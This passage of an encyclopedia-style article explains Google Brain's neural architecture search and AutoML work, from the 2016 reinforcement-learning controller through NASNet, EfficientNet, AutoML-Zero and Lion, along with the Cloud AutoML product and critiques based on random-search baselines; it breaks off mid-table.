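# Google Brain's neural architecture search and AutoML research

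## How Google Brain trained one network to design others

In neural architecture search (NAS), a program generates many candidate neural network designs, tests them, and uses the scores to look for better ones. Google Brain, a machine learning team inside Google, made the approach famous between 2016 and 2020. Its first programs searched for network designs, and a later one searched for whole learning algorithms. NAS is part of automated machine learning (AutoML), which uses computation to make choices that engineers otherwise make by hand. From 2018, Google also offered a commercial service under the AutoML name.

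People still disagree about how much of the design the programs did, given that researchers had limited which designs the programs could try. They also disagree about whether the work was a step towards recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements.

Google (2018) described the Brain team's job as research and systems engineering within a larger company-wide AI effort. The team remained separate until 20 April 2023, when Google DeepMind (2023) announced that Brain would merge with DeepMind, the company's other large AI laboratory. Four researchers appear repeatedly in the architecture search work. Quoc Le contributed to nearly all of it, and Barret Zoph wrote the first paper with him while on Brain's residency programme. Esteban Real was the first author of the papers that used a kind of artificial evolution to design networks,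 and Mingxing Tan was the first author of the 2019 paper on EfficientNet, a family of image recognition networks.

### Design by hand

A neural network passes data through layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer contains numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Ordinary training doesn't change the network's architecture, which is the number, types and sizes of its layers and how they connect. In 2016, engineers mostly chose the architecture from experience and by trial and error. "We do it by intuition," Le told MIT Technology Review in *Why Google’s CEO Is Excited About Automating Artificial Intelligence*.

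Designing an image network involves many choices. Most of its layers are convolutional, which means that a small grid of weights, called a filter, slides across the picture and turns each patch it covers into one number. For example, a 3×3 filter moving one pixel at a time over a 6×6 picture yields a 4×4 output (Hu, 2018, *Understanding AutoML and Neural Architecture Search*). For every layer, a designer has to choose the number of different filters, their height and width, and their stride, which is how far they move at each step. Le and Zoph (2017), in *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture*, put the number of possible designs for a typical ten-layer network at about 10 billion.

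The idea of having a program make these choices was already old. In *Neural Architecture Search*, Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2019) trace it to 1989, when researchers used genetic algorithms to propose architectures, and report that other search methods produced strong vision networks from 2013 onwards. They credit a paper by Zoph and Le with making NAS a mainstream research topic.

### How the search worked

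In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) observed that a string of symbols can usually specify a network's structure, so a program that writes such strings can propose networks. For this program they used another neural network, which they called the controller. The controller was a recurrent network, which works through a sequence step by step and carries information forward, so each choice could depend on the choices before it. It had two layers of 35 units each, which made it much smaller than the networks it designed.

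For each layer of an image network, the controller picked a filter height of 1, 3, 5 or 7, a width from the same four values, and 24, 36, 48 or 64 filters, which makes 64 possible combinations per layer. In some runs it also picked the strides. People write these lists of options, which define the search space, the set of designs the search can consider. At each step the controller assigned a probability to every option, and the program drew one at random according to those probabilities.

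Once the string was complete, the system built the network it described, called a child network, and trained it from scratch on images from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 60,000 tiny images in 10 classes. Each child trained on 45,000 images for 50 epochs, or passes through the data. The system then measured the child's accuracy on 5,000 other images, the validation set. The controller's reward was the highest validation accuracy from the last five epochs, cubed. Cubing widens the gaps between good networks. For example, accuracies of 0.80 and 0.90 differ by 0.10, while their cubes differ by about 0.22.

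Normal training works by calculus. It asks how a small change in each weight would change the error. That fails here, because the accuracy of a child is not a smooth function of the controller's weights; the choices in between are all-or-nothing. Zoph and Le turned to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a score for its actions, and specifically to REINFORCE, a rule that Ronald Williams had published in 1992:

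$$\nabla_{\theta} J \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_{\theta}\log P(a_t \mid a_{t-1},\ldots,a_1;\theta)\,(R_k-b)$$

Here θ is the controller's weights and J is its expected reward. The batch contains m children, each produced by T choices; a_t is the choice at step t, and R_k is the reward of child k. The baseline, b, is a running average of earlier children's rewards. The update makes the choices behind an above-average child more likely and those behind a below-average child less likely, in proportion to the child's distance from the average.

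This example of the update uses invented numbers and covers one choice, the filter height in a single layer. The controller starts by giving each of the four heights a probability of 25%, then samples two children. Child A has height 3 and reaches 90% accuracy, for a reward of 0.729. Child B has height 7 and reaches 80%, for a reward of 0.512. With a baseline of 0.60, A's reward is 0.129 above the baseline and B's is 0.088 below it.

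The controller holds a raw score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. The gradient of log P with respect to an option's score is one minus its probability if the controller drew that option, and the negative of its probability if it did not. So the raw score of height 3 rises by ½(0.129 × 0.75 + 0.088 × 0.25), or 0.059. The score of height 7 falls by ½(0.129 × 0.25 + 0.088 × 0.75), or 0.049, and the scores of heights 1 and 5 each fall by 0.005. Changing the scores by exactly these amounts raises the probability of height 3 to 26.5% and lowers that of height 7 to 23.8%. In the real system the steps were far smaller and changed weights that all the controller's choices share, so an update based on one layer's choice could also shift the choices for other layers.

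Without the baseline, both rewards in this example would be positive, and the same two children would have made height 7 *more* likely, even though the worse network used it. Such mistakes cancel out over enough samples, but here each sample requires fully training a network. The system trained 800 children at a time, each on its own graphics processor (GPU). It started with 6-layer children and added 2 layers after every 1,600 children.

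Whether this counts as reinforcement learning is partly a matter of taste. No outside environment responds between one choice and the next, and the only reward comes at the end. Elsken and colleagues find it more natural to treat the whole architecture as one action, which reduces the task to a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts.

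Simple chains of layers could not compete with the best human designs of 2016, many of which had skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the next layer to a later one. Zoph and Le therefore let the controller add skip connections too. At each new layer, the controller computed the probability that each earlier layer should feed into it, and the program sampled a yes or no for each. Because these choices were also sampled from probabilities, the update rule stayed almost unchanged. Random connections can produce networks that do not run, so the researchers added repair rules. A layer with no input received the original image, any output that no later layer used went to the final classifier, and when two inputs differed in size, the smaller was padded with zeros.

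### Results on pictures and text

The CIFAR-10 search tested 12,800 child networks. Zoph and Le took the one with the best validation accuracy and tried a small grid of training settings, such as the learning rate. They trained the best version to convergence and only then measured its error on the test pictures. They repeated this for several versions of the search space. The table compares their networks with two versions of DenseNet, a human design in which each layer feeds all later layers in its block.

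| Network | Layers | Weights (millions) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search without strides or pooling | 15 | 4.2 | 5.50% |
| Search that also chose strides | 20 | 2.5 | 6.01% |
| Search with two pooling layers | 39 | 7.1 | 4.47% |
| The same network, 40 more filters per layer | 39 | 37.4 | 3.65% |
| DenseNet | 100 | 27.2 | 3.74% |
| DenseNet-BC (newer) | 190 | 25.6 | 3.46% |

In the third version, the researchers themselves placed the two pooling layers, which shrink the picture as it passes through the network, at layers 13 and 24. The best network from the search had an error of 4.47%. The researchers then widened every layer by 40 filters, which cut the error to 3.65%, against 3.74% for the DenseNet they considered comparable. That is a difference of nine pictures on a test set of 10,000. Their network was also 1.05 times as fast, though it had more weights. The newer DenseNet was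 better than both. Zoph and Le wrote in their summary that the method "rivals" the best human architecture, which is about the strongest claim these results support.

They also altered the 15-layer network to test whether the connections between its layers mattered. Removing all the skip connections raised the error from 5.50% to 7.97%, while connecting every layer to every other raised it only to 5.56%. So the skip connections mattered a lot, but the particular pattern the controller chose was barely better than including them all.

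The method had a clearer win on text. The benchmark was Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text on which models learn to predict the next word. The usual score is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. Recurrent networks were the standard tool. They use a formula called the recurrent cell to combine the current word with a memory of the words before it. The simplest cell is h_t = tanh(W₁x_t + W₂h_{t−1}), where x_t is the current input, h_{t−1} is the previous state and the Ws are weights. The most popular cell in 2016 was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a more elaborate design from 1997.

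Here the controller designed only the cell, which was a tree of small calculations. At the bottom of the tree, eight nodes each took in the current input and the previous state, and the nodes above merged their results in pairs until one output remained. For each node, the controller chose whether to add the two inputs or multiply them element by element, and which of four functions to apply to the result. It also chose where to attach an extra memory variable like the LSTM's. In a toy version with two bottom nodes, one might compute tanh(W₁x_t + W₂h_{t−1}), the other might multiply W₃x_t by W₄h_{t−1} and set negative values to zero, and the top node might multiply the two results. The full tree allowed about 6 × 10¹⁶ cells, of which the controller could test 15,000. Each child network trained for 35 epochs, and the reward was a constant divided by the square of the validation perplexity.

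The best model reached a perplexity of 62.4, against 66.0 for the previous record holder, a recurrent highway network. Part of that gap is due to size, because the new model had 54 million weights and the highway network had 24 million. A fairer comparison is a version of the new model with 25 million weights, which still beat the highway network with a perplexity of 64.0 and ran more than twice as fast. In a control experiment on the same task, the trained controller also did better than random search, which draws candidates at random from the search space and keeps the best.

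A cell that suits one small dataset might not work on others, so Zoph and Le tried it on other tasks. In predicting characters instead of words, a model with the new cell needed 1.228 bits per character, compared with 1.243 for an LSTM of the same size. They also put the cell into Google's translation system, which engineers had tuned for LSTMs, and English-to-German translation improved by 0.5 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. They called that gain "not huge", but they had not retuned the system for the new cell.

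### From research to Cloud AutoML

Google planned to use the method for more than benchmarks. In May 2017 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented the research at the company's developer conference under the name AutoML. In Google's *Making AI work for everyone*, he wrote that only a small community had the expertise to design neural networks. He hoped that in three to five years AutoML would let hundreds of thousands of developers "design new neural nets for their particular needs". Le and Zoph stated much the same aim that day, but prefaced it with "if we succeed". Google also had a business reason. MIT Technology Review noted that the company was trailing Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing and wanted to be the place where companies did their machine learning.

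The service, Cloud AutoML, followed on 17 January 2018. Vanian (2018) described the launch as part of Google's push to sell its cloud to businesses. Fei-Fei Li, chief scientist at Google Cloud AI, and Jia Li, its head of research and development (BigDATAwire, 2018), wrote Google's announcement, *Cloud AutoML*. They promised that businesses with limited expertise could build their own high-quality models, a simple one in minutes and a production-ready one in as little as a day. The first product, AutoML Vision, sorted images into categories that the customer defined. Disney was using it to tag merchandise by character, and the Zoological Society of London hoped to use it to label animals in the millions of pictures from its camera traps. Versions for translation and text analysis came in July 2018, according to Hu.

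The announcement named two techniques, NAS and transfer learning. Transfer learning takes a network already trained on a large collection of pictures, keeps most of what it has learned, and retrains the last part on the customer's own pictures. It is quick and needs little data. Amy Unruh, a Google engineer, explained both techniques on the Google Cloud Platform Podcast's *Cloud AutoML Vision with Amy Unruh and Sara Robinson*. She described transfer learning as the way to train on a customer's new categories. She was vaguer about NAS, saying that the product was "leveraging the results" of architecture search, in particular the practice of building networks by stacking cells. (A cell here is a small block of operations that a network repeats many times, unrelated to the recurrent cell above.) Google's researchers had probably run the searches beforehand, and customers mostly got the resulting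 networks. A fresh search of the 2016 kind, with thousands of child networks to train, would not fit into minutes or a day. Google did not spell this out, however, and it may have run a search that needed less computation for some customers.

That vagueness drew criticism. The applied research group Fast Forward Labs (2018) observed that Google's marketing had tied the term "automated machine learning" to neural networks that design neural networks. It also took up a point from fast.ai, an organisation that teaches deep learning, that pairing transfer learning with NAS combines opposite assumptions. Transfer learning works because one network can serve many similar problems, whereas offering architecture search to everybody only makes sense if each problem needs its own network. A new architecture also has no trained weights to transfer, so it must learn from scratch, which takes more data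 than most small businesses have. The techniques do combine well if a few researchers search for architectures and publish what they find, and everyone else adapts the published networks, but then hundreds of thousands of developers have no need to design architectures. For most of them, collecting and cleaning the data was harder and took longer than designing the architecture.

Rachel Thomas, a co-founder of fast.ai, gave a keynote at the 2019 AutoML workshop titled *Lessons Learned from Helping 200,000 non-ML experts use ML*. In the abstract, Thomas (2019) wrote that fast.ai had helped more than 200,000 non-experts use state-of-the-art machine learning through teaching, software and research, without any methods from the AutoML literature. This is good evidence that non-experts can manage without AutoML, but weaker evidence that they would not benefit from it, since people who sign up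 for a course have already decided to learn to program these systems.

Google's case for AutoML Vision was about people who had not built models themselves. Before 2018, its cloud customers could either use a ready-made image service with fixed categories or write and train their own model. Sara Robinson, Unruh's colleague, said on the podcast that the ready-made service could tell that her photographs showed clouds but not what type. She gathered pictures of ten types, labeled them with a meteorologist's help, and used AutoML Vision to get a model that told them apart, without writing any model code. Google also reported more accurate results than generic services on CIFAR and on ImageNet, a dataset with about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 classes, though the announcement gave no figures. None of this requires a new architecture for each customer, so the critics' objection weakens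 Pichai's 2017 forecast more than it weakens the case for the product.

Google has since separated the two. It shut down the original AutoML Vision in July 2024 and moved customers to Vertex AI, its general machine learning platform. According to Google Cloud, that platform's AutoML services for text and video closed in June and July 2025, and customers now adapt Gemini, Google's large general-purpose model, for those jobs. In April 2026 Vertex AI became the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *With Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, Google brings agentic development and control* (2026). The platform still offers AutoML as a no-code option for images and tables. Google Cloud's *Train and use your own models* lists the tasks AutoML can automate as data preparation, model selection, the tuning of training settings, and deployment.

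Architecture search is a separate product on the same platform, meant for a very different customer. In *About Agent Platform Vertex AI Neural Architecture Search*, Google Cloud warns customers not to expect to "just bring your data" and get a good result. It advises against using the tool with limited training data and recommends it only to firms that have exhausted conventional methods and have a team with some idea of which parts of an architecture to vary. Google estimates that the tool can save such a team about six months of engineering. A typical search runs some 2,000 trials on a proxy task, a smaller stand-in for the real training job that takes less computing. In Google's example for an average customer, the search alone uses 250 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), and the total cost is about $12,700.

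## The case that search can do the designer's work

The 2016 search had roughly matched human designers on small images. People who hoped that computation could take over much of the designer's work still had to show that search could beat designers on larger problems, and with less human help. Their basic argument was that computing would probably keep getting cheaper, so a search that only equaled a good designer would become more attractive every year. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) described the field's aim as "spending machine compute time instead of human research time", and remarked that today's large computing budget is likely to be tomorrow's small one.

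### NASNet: a cell that transfers

Running the 2016 method directly on ImageNet would have taken many months. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) searched for a good cell on CIFAR-10, then stacked copies of it into a bigger network for ImageNet. Only the cell's design carried over, since each copy had its own weights and the ImageNet networks were trained from scratch.

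The search designed two cells. A normal cell produces a grid of numbers with the same height and width as its input, while a reduction cell halves both. The researchers arranged the cells by hand, separating runs of normal cells with reduction cells, and set the number of repeats and filters. The design of the cells doesn't depend on the size of the picture or the depth of the network, so the same cells can be used for 32-pixel and 331-pixel pictures.

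Inside each cell the controller built five blocks, starting from the outputs of the two previous cells. It made five choices per block:

1. a first input, either one of those two outputs or the result of an earlier block;
2. a second input, from the same options;
3. an operation for the first input, from a list of 13 that included several convolutions, several kinds of pooling and "leave unchanged";
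4. an operation for the second input, from the same list;
5. whether to add the two results or place them side by side.

Any block's result that no later block used went into the cell's output. Each block took five choices, so two cells of five blocks took 50 in all. A block might, for example, apply a 3×3 convolution to the previous cell's output and add the output of the cell before that, unchanged. Adding the earlier output unchanged amounts to a skip connection, and Zoph and colleagues found that adding more of these between cells by hand did not help.

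The search trained 20,000 child networks for 20 epochs each. The researchers then trained the top 250 fully and kept the best. The largest ImageNet network built from its cells, NASNet-A, classified 82.7% of images correctly, 1.2 percentage points more than the best published human design. The paper's summary gives the reduction in computation as 28%, but its results table lists 23.8 billion operations per image against 32.0 billion, a reduction of about 26%.

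SENet, a human design that was unpublished at the time, also reached 82.7%, so people had kept pace on accuracy. But SENet needed 42.3 billion operations, so *AutoML for large scale image classification and object detection* (2017) could claim that NASNet roughly halved the computation needed for the best result. A small NASNet for phones scored 74.0%, against 70.9% for a hand-designed network that used a similar amount of computation. The cells also improved object detection, where a system using them scored 43.1% on the standard measure, four points above the previous best. The search had used neither ImageNet nor object detection, so the cells had not simply overfitted CIFAR-10.

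### Evolution in place of the controller

Other members of the team replaced the controller with simulated evolution. *Using Evolutionary AutoML to Discover Neural Network Architectures* (Real, 2018) described a first attempt that started from a thousand identical networks with no hidden layers. At each step the program picked two networks at random, deleted the less accurate one, and added a slightly altered copy of the other. An alteration, or mutation, might remove a convolution or add a skip connection. The resulting networks were comparable to the human designs of the time.

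The researchers deliberately kept the mutations small. If a single mutation could turn a starting network into a leading human design, the researchers would have written the answer into the mutation, which Real called "rigging the outcome". With small mutations, the improvement has to come from selection. Real conceded that people had still supplied the "high-quality bricks", such as convolutions.

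Real, Aggarwal and colleagues then evolved NASNet's cells in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018). Their program kept a population of 100 networks. In each cycle it drew 25 at random, copied the most accurate, and usually changed one input or operation in the copy. It trained the new network, added it to the population, and removed the *oldest* member, regardless of its accuracy. The usual practice had been to remove the worst member, but training is noisy, so a mediocre design can score well by luck and then produce offspring for the rest of the experiment. When the oldest member is removed instead, a design lasts only if its descendants also score well when they train from scratch.

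In five side-by-side runs of each method, evolution ended with about the same accuracy as the controller, got good results sooner and produced networks that needed less computation. The best, AmoebaNet-A, scored 82.8% on ImageNet at NASNet's size and 83.9% when enlarged. Real and colleagues also checked whether such scores could instead be explained by a training technique introduced with NASNet, which randomly switches off paths through the cell, and found that it added only 0.3 points.

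### EfficientNet: accuracy per unit of computation

A search that rewards accuracy alone has no reason to prefer a small network. Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, used a score that also counts the floating-point operations (FLOPs), or arithmetic steps, a network needs for one picture:

$$\text{score}=\text{accuracy}\times\left(\frac{\text{FLOPs}}{\text{target}}\right)^{-0.07}$$

The target was 400 million FLOPs. Doubling a network's FLOPs multiplies the second factor by 2^−0.07, or about 0.953. A network with 77.1% accuracy would have to reach about 80.9% (77.1 ÷ 0.953) for the doubling to break even. Halving the FLOPs would be worthwhile as long as accuracy stayed above about 73.4%.

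The exponent came from *MnasNet* (2018), an earlier project by Tan, Le and others that searched for phone networks and timed each candidate on a real phone. They had found that doubling the running time usually raised accuracy by about 5% in relative terms. With an exponent of −0.07, a network that makes this trade gets about the same score as before, so a design scores higher only if it improves on the usual trade-off.

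Tan and Le also reused MnasNet's search space, which divides a network into blocks and lets each block have its own kind of layer, whereas NASNet repeats the same cells throughout. The options for the number and width of layers stay close to those of MobileNetV2, a human design. The search produced one network, EfficientNet-B0, which scored 77.1% on ImageNet with 5.3 million weights and 0.39 billion FLOPs. ResNet-50, a standard human design, scored 76.0% with about five times the weights and eleven times the FLOPs.

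The search found only B0. Tan and Le devised the rule that turned it into a family of larger networks, B1 to B7. Designers usually enlarged a network in one direction, by adding layers (depth), adding filters (width) or feeding in larger pictures (resolution). Tan and Le found that each of these soon gives diminishing returns, and enlarged all three together:

$$\text{depth}=1.2^{\phi},\qquad \text{width}=1.1^{\phi},\qquad \text{resolution}=1.15^{\phi}$$

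Here φ sets how much more computation to use. FLOPs grow in proportion to depth and to the squares of width and resolution, so raising φ by 1 multiplies them by 1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15², or about 1.92. The researchers required this product to be near 2 and picked 1.2, 1.1 and 1.15 with a small grid search, which tries combinations of evenly spaced values.

EfficientNet-B7 reached 84.3% accuracy on ImageNet, matching the record held by a network trained with GPipe, a software library for very large models. B7 had 8.4 times fewer weights and ran about six times as fast on a CPU. The GPipe network was an enlarged version of AmoebaNet, whose design was also found by search.

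| Network | Source of the basic design | Weights (millions) | FLOPs (billions) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | People | 26 | 4.1 | 76.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Search | 5.3 | 0.39 | 77.1% |
| SENet | People | 146 | 42 | 82.7% |
| NASNet-A | Search | 89 | 24 | 82.7% |
| AmoebaNet-A | Search | 87 | 23 | 82.8% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | Search, enlarged by rule | 19 | 4.2 | 82.9% |
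| AmoebaNet-A, enlarged | Search, enlarged by hand | 469 | 104 | 83.9% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | Search, enlarged by rule | 66 | 37 | 84.3% |
| GPipe's AmoebaNet | Search, enlarged by hand | 557 | not given | 84.3% |

Tan and Le tested the rule by enlarging B0 to about 1.8 billion FLOPs. Enlarging it in a single direction gave 78.9% to 79.1% accuracy, and enlarging it in all three gave 81.1%. The rule also improved human designs, raising MobileNetV2, for example, from 72.0% to 77.4% at 1.3 billion FLOPs. EfficientNet-B1, enlarged by the same rule, scored 79.1% with 0.7 billion, which suggests that the starting point found by search mattered as well. But Tan and Le also credited training settings customised for EfficientNet, so the search doesn't explain the whole gap.

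### AutoML-Zero: starting from an empty program

In all these searches, people had invented both the parts being arranged and the method used to train every candidate. *AutoML-Zero* was meant to remove both kinds of help. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) wrote in their entry for an evolutionary computing prize that it "aims to rediscover machine learning itself".

Their candidates were short computer programs with three parts. Setup runs once and can set starting values. Predict receives an example, such as a picture, and writes a number to a fixed place in memory as its prediction. Learn then receives the correct answer and can change anything in memory. During training the system alternates Predict and Learn, one example at a time. It then runs Predict alone on new examples and measures its accuracy.

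The programs could use 65 basic operations on numbers, vectors and matrices, such as addition, sine, maximum, matrix multiplication and drawing a random number. The researchers chose these operations by imagining a school curriculum that stops just short of calculus. The list therefore had no derivatives, so a program that learned by following a gradient would have to compute it from simpler operations.

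The evolutionary cycle resembled AmoebaNet's, except that every program in the main experiment started out empty. The system drew ten programs at random, copied the best, mutated the copy and removed the oldest. A mutation could insert or delete an instruction, change one instruction's inputs, output or constants, or replace a whole part of the program with random instructions. Because the test problems were tiny, each processor core could try thousands of programs a second, and one experiment evaluated about a trillion.

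It needed those numbers because good programs were so rare. Even when the task was to fit a straight-line relationship and only the necessary operations were allowed, about one random program in 10 million beat the standard method. In the accompanying blog post, Real and Liang (2020) put the figure for harder cases at one in a trillion and reported that evolution could be tens of thousands of times faster than random search.

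In one early experiment, evolution rediscovered a neural network together with backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how each weight contributed to an error. Written as equations, the prediction was:

$$h=Mx,\qquad \hat{y}=w\cdot\max(0,h)$$

Here x is the input, M holds the first layer's weights and w the second layer's. The program multiplies the input by M, sets negative values to zero and combines the rest using w. Its Learn part was:

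$$\delta=\eta\,(y-\hat{y})\,\mathbf{1}[h>0],\qquad M\leftarrow M+(\delta\odot w)\,x^{\top},\qquad w\leftarrow w+\delta$$

The evolved program multiplies the error, y − ŷ, by a learning rate, η, and keeps the result only for the units that were active (the term **1**[h>0] is 1 for those and 0 for the rest). It multiplies this by w, element by element, to get each first-layer unit's share of the error, and then by the input to get the change in M. Backpropagation would make exactly the same change to the first layer. For the second layer, the program only approximates the correct change to w, which also depends on how active each unit was. The program's change is always in the right direction but may be the wrong size. With a learning rate of 0.1, an error of 0.2 and an activity of 0.5, the correct change is 0.01, while the program makes a change of 0.02.

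The researchers had given this experiment strong hints. They generated the data with two-layer networks, allowed only the operations such a network needs, and fixed the length of each part of the program. When the search used a single problem, the evolved program just stored the right weights as constants, but a learning procedure appeared when the search used many problems, such as 100.

The main experiment dropped these hints. Each problem was to tell two classes of picture apart, such as two of the ten in CIFAR-10. Predict and Learn could each use 58 of the operations. In 13 of 20 runs, the resulting program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs of classes that the search had not used. The researchers then tested the best program on full-size CIFAR-10 pictures. It scored 84.06%, against 82.22% for a two-layer network and 77.65% for a simpler linear method. They had tuned the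 two comparison methods with as much computation as they used to find and tune the evolved program. The evolved program also won on three other datasets, by 0.4 to 3 points.

The program's advantage came from techniques researchers already knew. It added noise to the input, multiplied two versions of the input through a matrix of weights, and scaled each gradient to a standard length. It also made its final predictions with the sum of all the weights it had held during training, which works like averaging them. Removing that last technique lowered accuracy by 4.1 points, while removing the noise lowered it by only 0.2.

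Three further experiments tested whether evolution would adapt a program to its problem. They started from the rediscovered network, and each had 30 runs and 30 control runs:

| Problem | Change that appeared | Runs | Control runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 training examples instead of 800 | Noise inside the network | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 10 passes through the data instead of 100 | A learning rate that shrinks over time | 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
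| 10 classes instead of 2 | A learning rate computed from the average weight | 24 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The first two changes resemble what a human engineer would do. Noise makes a network less likely to memorise a small dataset, and a shrinking learning rate helps when training time is short. The researchers could not explain the third. The controls make it unlikely that the changes arose by luck, though in the first experiment the control runs had ten times as many training steps as well as more data.

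These results were far from practical use. An accuracy of 84% on two classes is poor compared with NASNet's 97.6% on all ten. The evolved programs could not express convolution. They also could not express batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales values across a group of examples, because they handled one example at a time. They had no loops, so evolution would have had to discover each layer of a deeper network separately.

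People also had to repair the programs. Some set the learning rate to the length of a certain vector, which happened to work well on the small test problems but badly on larger images. The researchers had to find such lines by reading the code and replace them with a tunable constant. They also had to work out what the code did, using software to strip out instructions that had no effect and then removing the remaining pieces one at a time to see which mattered. Real and Liang called the work preliminary and wrote that they had "yet to evolve fundamentally new algorithms".

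### Lion: a useful descendant

Three years later, a Google team that included Real, Liang and Le did find a useful algorithm this way, with a much narrower search. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched only for an optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. They allowed 45 mathematical functions and started every search from AdamW, the usual human-designed choice, instead of an empty program. The best of more than 2 million random programs they tried was still clearly worse than AdamW.

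The result, Lion, is simpler than AdamW. Leaving aside a standard term that shrinks the weights slightly, it is:

$$\text{update}=\operatorname{sign}(0.9\,m+0.1\,g),\qquad m\leftarrow 0.99\,m+0.01\,g$$

Here g is the current gradient and m is a running average of past gradients. Lion uses only the sign of their mixture, so every weight moves by the same amount and only the direction varies. Lion needs less memory than AdamW, which also stores a running average of squared gradients for every weight.

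Lion's simple form is partly the work of people. After the software had removed redundant steps, the evolved program still contained an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine that Lion omits. It computed the sign indirectly, by dividing a number by its absolute value. Its constants work out to roughly 0.899 and 0.997, compared with 0.9 and 0.99 in Lion.

Lion improved the ImageNet accuracy of one family of networks by up to 2 points and cut the computation for training on a larger image collection by up to a factor of five. Google adopted it for a model that predicts clicks on search advertisements. But on some large language and image-text datasets, Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference from AdamW, and Lion's advantage shrank when each training step used fewer than 64 examples.

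A separate evolutionary search, in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), also produced an optimizer that relies on signs, although it kept parts of Adam and its test runs lasted only 500 steps. According to *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), the abrupt jump in Lion's sign function can prevent some models from converging. A refined version, RLion, replaces the jump with a smooth curve.

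## The case that people did most of the design, and what the searches cost

The searches behind NASNet and EfficientNet produced networks that equalled or beat the best human designs. But people had chosen the building blocks, fixed the overall layout and worked out the training methods, so some researchers suspected that a much cruder search would have done nearly as well. It was also unclear whether the results were worth the computing bill.

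### Random search

One way to measure what a search method contributes is to compare it with random search in the same search space. If the two do about equally well, most of the credit belongs to the people who designed the space.

Zoph and Le's controller beat random search on the language task, both in its best network and in the average of its top networks, but they reported no such comparison on CIFAR-10 images.

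For NASNet, Zoph and colleagues compared the controller with random search, using the same amount of computing for each. The controller's best network was just over one percentage point more accurate than random search's best. They measured this after only 20 epochs of training, so the gap between fully trained networks could have been different. This gap was smaller than the one in the 2016 work, which they took as a sign that the new search space was well constructed.

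A lot of human knowledge went into that space. The researchers picked the 13 operations because they were common in published networks, and they took the idea of repeating a block from human designs such as ResNet. They also ran small experiments to design the space. For example, they found that one kind of convolution worked better when applied twice, so they had the system apply it twice wherever the controller chose it.

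Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, argued that earlier comparisons had used a weak form of random search. Some had tried only a handful of random designs, and others had wasted time training every bad design in full. To drop bad designs early, their version trains each random design for one epoch, keeps the best quarter, trains those four times as long, and repeats. Starting from 256 designs, 64 would reach 4 epochs, 16 would reach 16, 4 would reach 64, and one would reach 256. That takes at most 1,280 epochs of training, compared with 65,536 for training all 256 designs in full.

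In nine GPU-days, this method tried more than 700 designs for CIFAR-10. Li and Talwalkar trained the winner ten times from different random starting points, and its best run had an error of 2.85%, slightly better than the 2.89% published for ENAS, a successor to NASNet's search that needed far less computation. However, this compares the best of ten runs with a single published figure, and the ten runs averaged 3.03%. DARTS, a 2018 method that used the same search space, averaged 2.76%, about a quarter of a percentage point better than random search.

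Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018) had reported a much larger gap in the ENAS paper, *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*. One random pair of cells had an error of 6.77%, against 3.54% for the pair their search found. Their search space was somewhat different, but the two results are compatible. A single random design is likely to be poor, while a few hundred tries will probably include a good one if people have filled the space with sensible options. Random search fails in AutoML-Zero's space, where good programs are extremely rare. So how much the search method matters depends largely on how much people have already narrowed the options.

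Li and Talwalkar also found that none of 12 papers introducing new search methods at leading conferences since 2018 was exactly reproducible. Half had not released their search code, and the rest had not given the random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. This is a strict standard, and failing it doesn't make a result wrong. When Li and Talwalkar reran DARTS, they got an average error of 2.78%, close to the published figure. But their own weight-sharing method, described below, varied from 2.85% to 3.00% over six runs. Most of the papers reported only their best network, probably from a single search, so small differences between methods were weak evidence that one was better.

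### Better training for an old design

New architectures are often introduced with new training techniques, which makes it hard to tell which of the two helped. One such technique is cutout, which blanks out a random square in each training picture. A large NASNet had a slightly higher error on CIFAR-10 than a hand-designed network of similar size when both were trained without cutout (2.97% against 2.86%), but a lower error when both were trained with it (2.40% against 2.56%).

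Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting ResNets*, tried to separate these effects on ImageNet. Zoph himself was one of the two people who led the study. The team took a 200-layer ResNet, a design from 2015, and added newer training techniques one at a time. Two of them helped most:

- Label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the right answer, added 1.3 points.
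- Weakening the penalty on large weights added 1.5 points, once other protections against memorising the training pictures were in place.

Training for 350 epochs instead of 90 lowered accuracy by 0.5 points until the team added those protections. Altogether, better training raised accuracy from 79.0% to 82.2% with no change to the architecture. Two small architectural changes, both devised by people, then raised it to 83.4%. Training accounted for about three quarters of the total gain.

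Bello and colleagues also disagreed with EfficientNet's rule for enlarging networks, which they thought relied too much on experiments with small models. They trained ResNets of many sizes for the full 350 epochs and found little benefit from images larger than about 320 pixels across, while EfficientNet-B7 uses 600. Smaller images also gave EfficientNets a better trade-off between speed and accuracy.

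The resulting family, ResNet-RS, roughly matched the accuracy of EfficientNets and trained 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast on TPUs, Google's own machine learning chips. The comparison is reasonably fair, because the team closely followed EfficientNet's training recipe. But EfficientNet kept some real advantages, as two networks with the same accuracy show:

| | ResNet-RS-350 | EfficientNet-B6 |
|---|---|---|
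| ImageNet accuracy | 84.0% | 84.0% |
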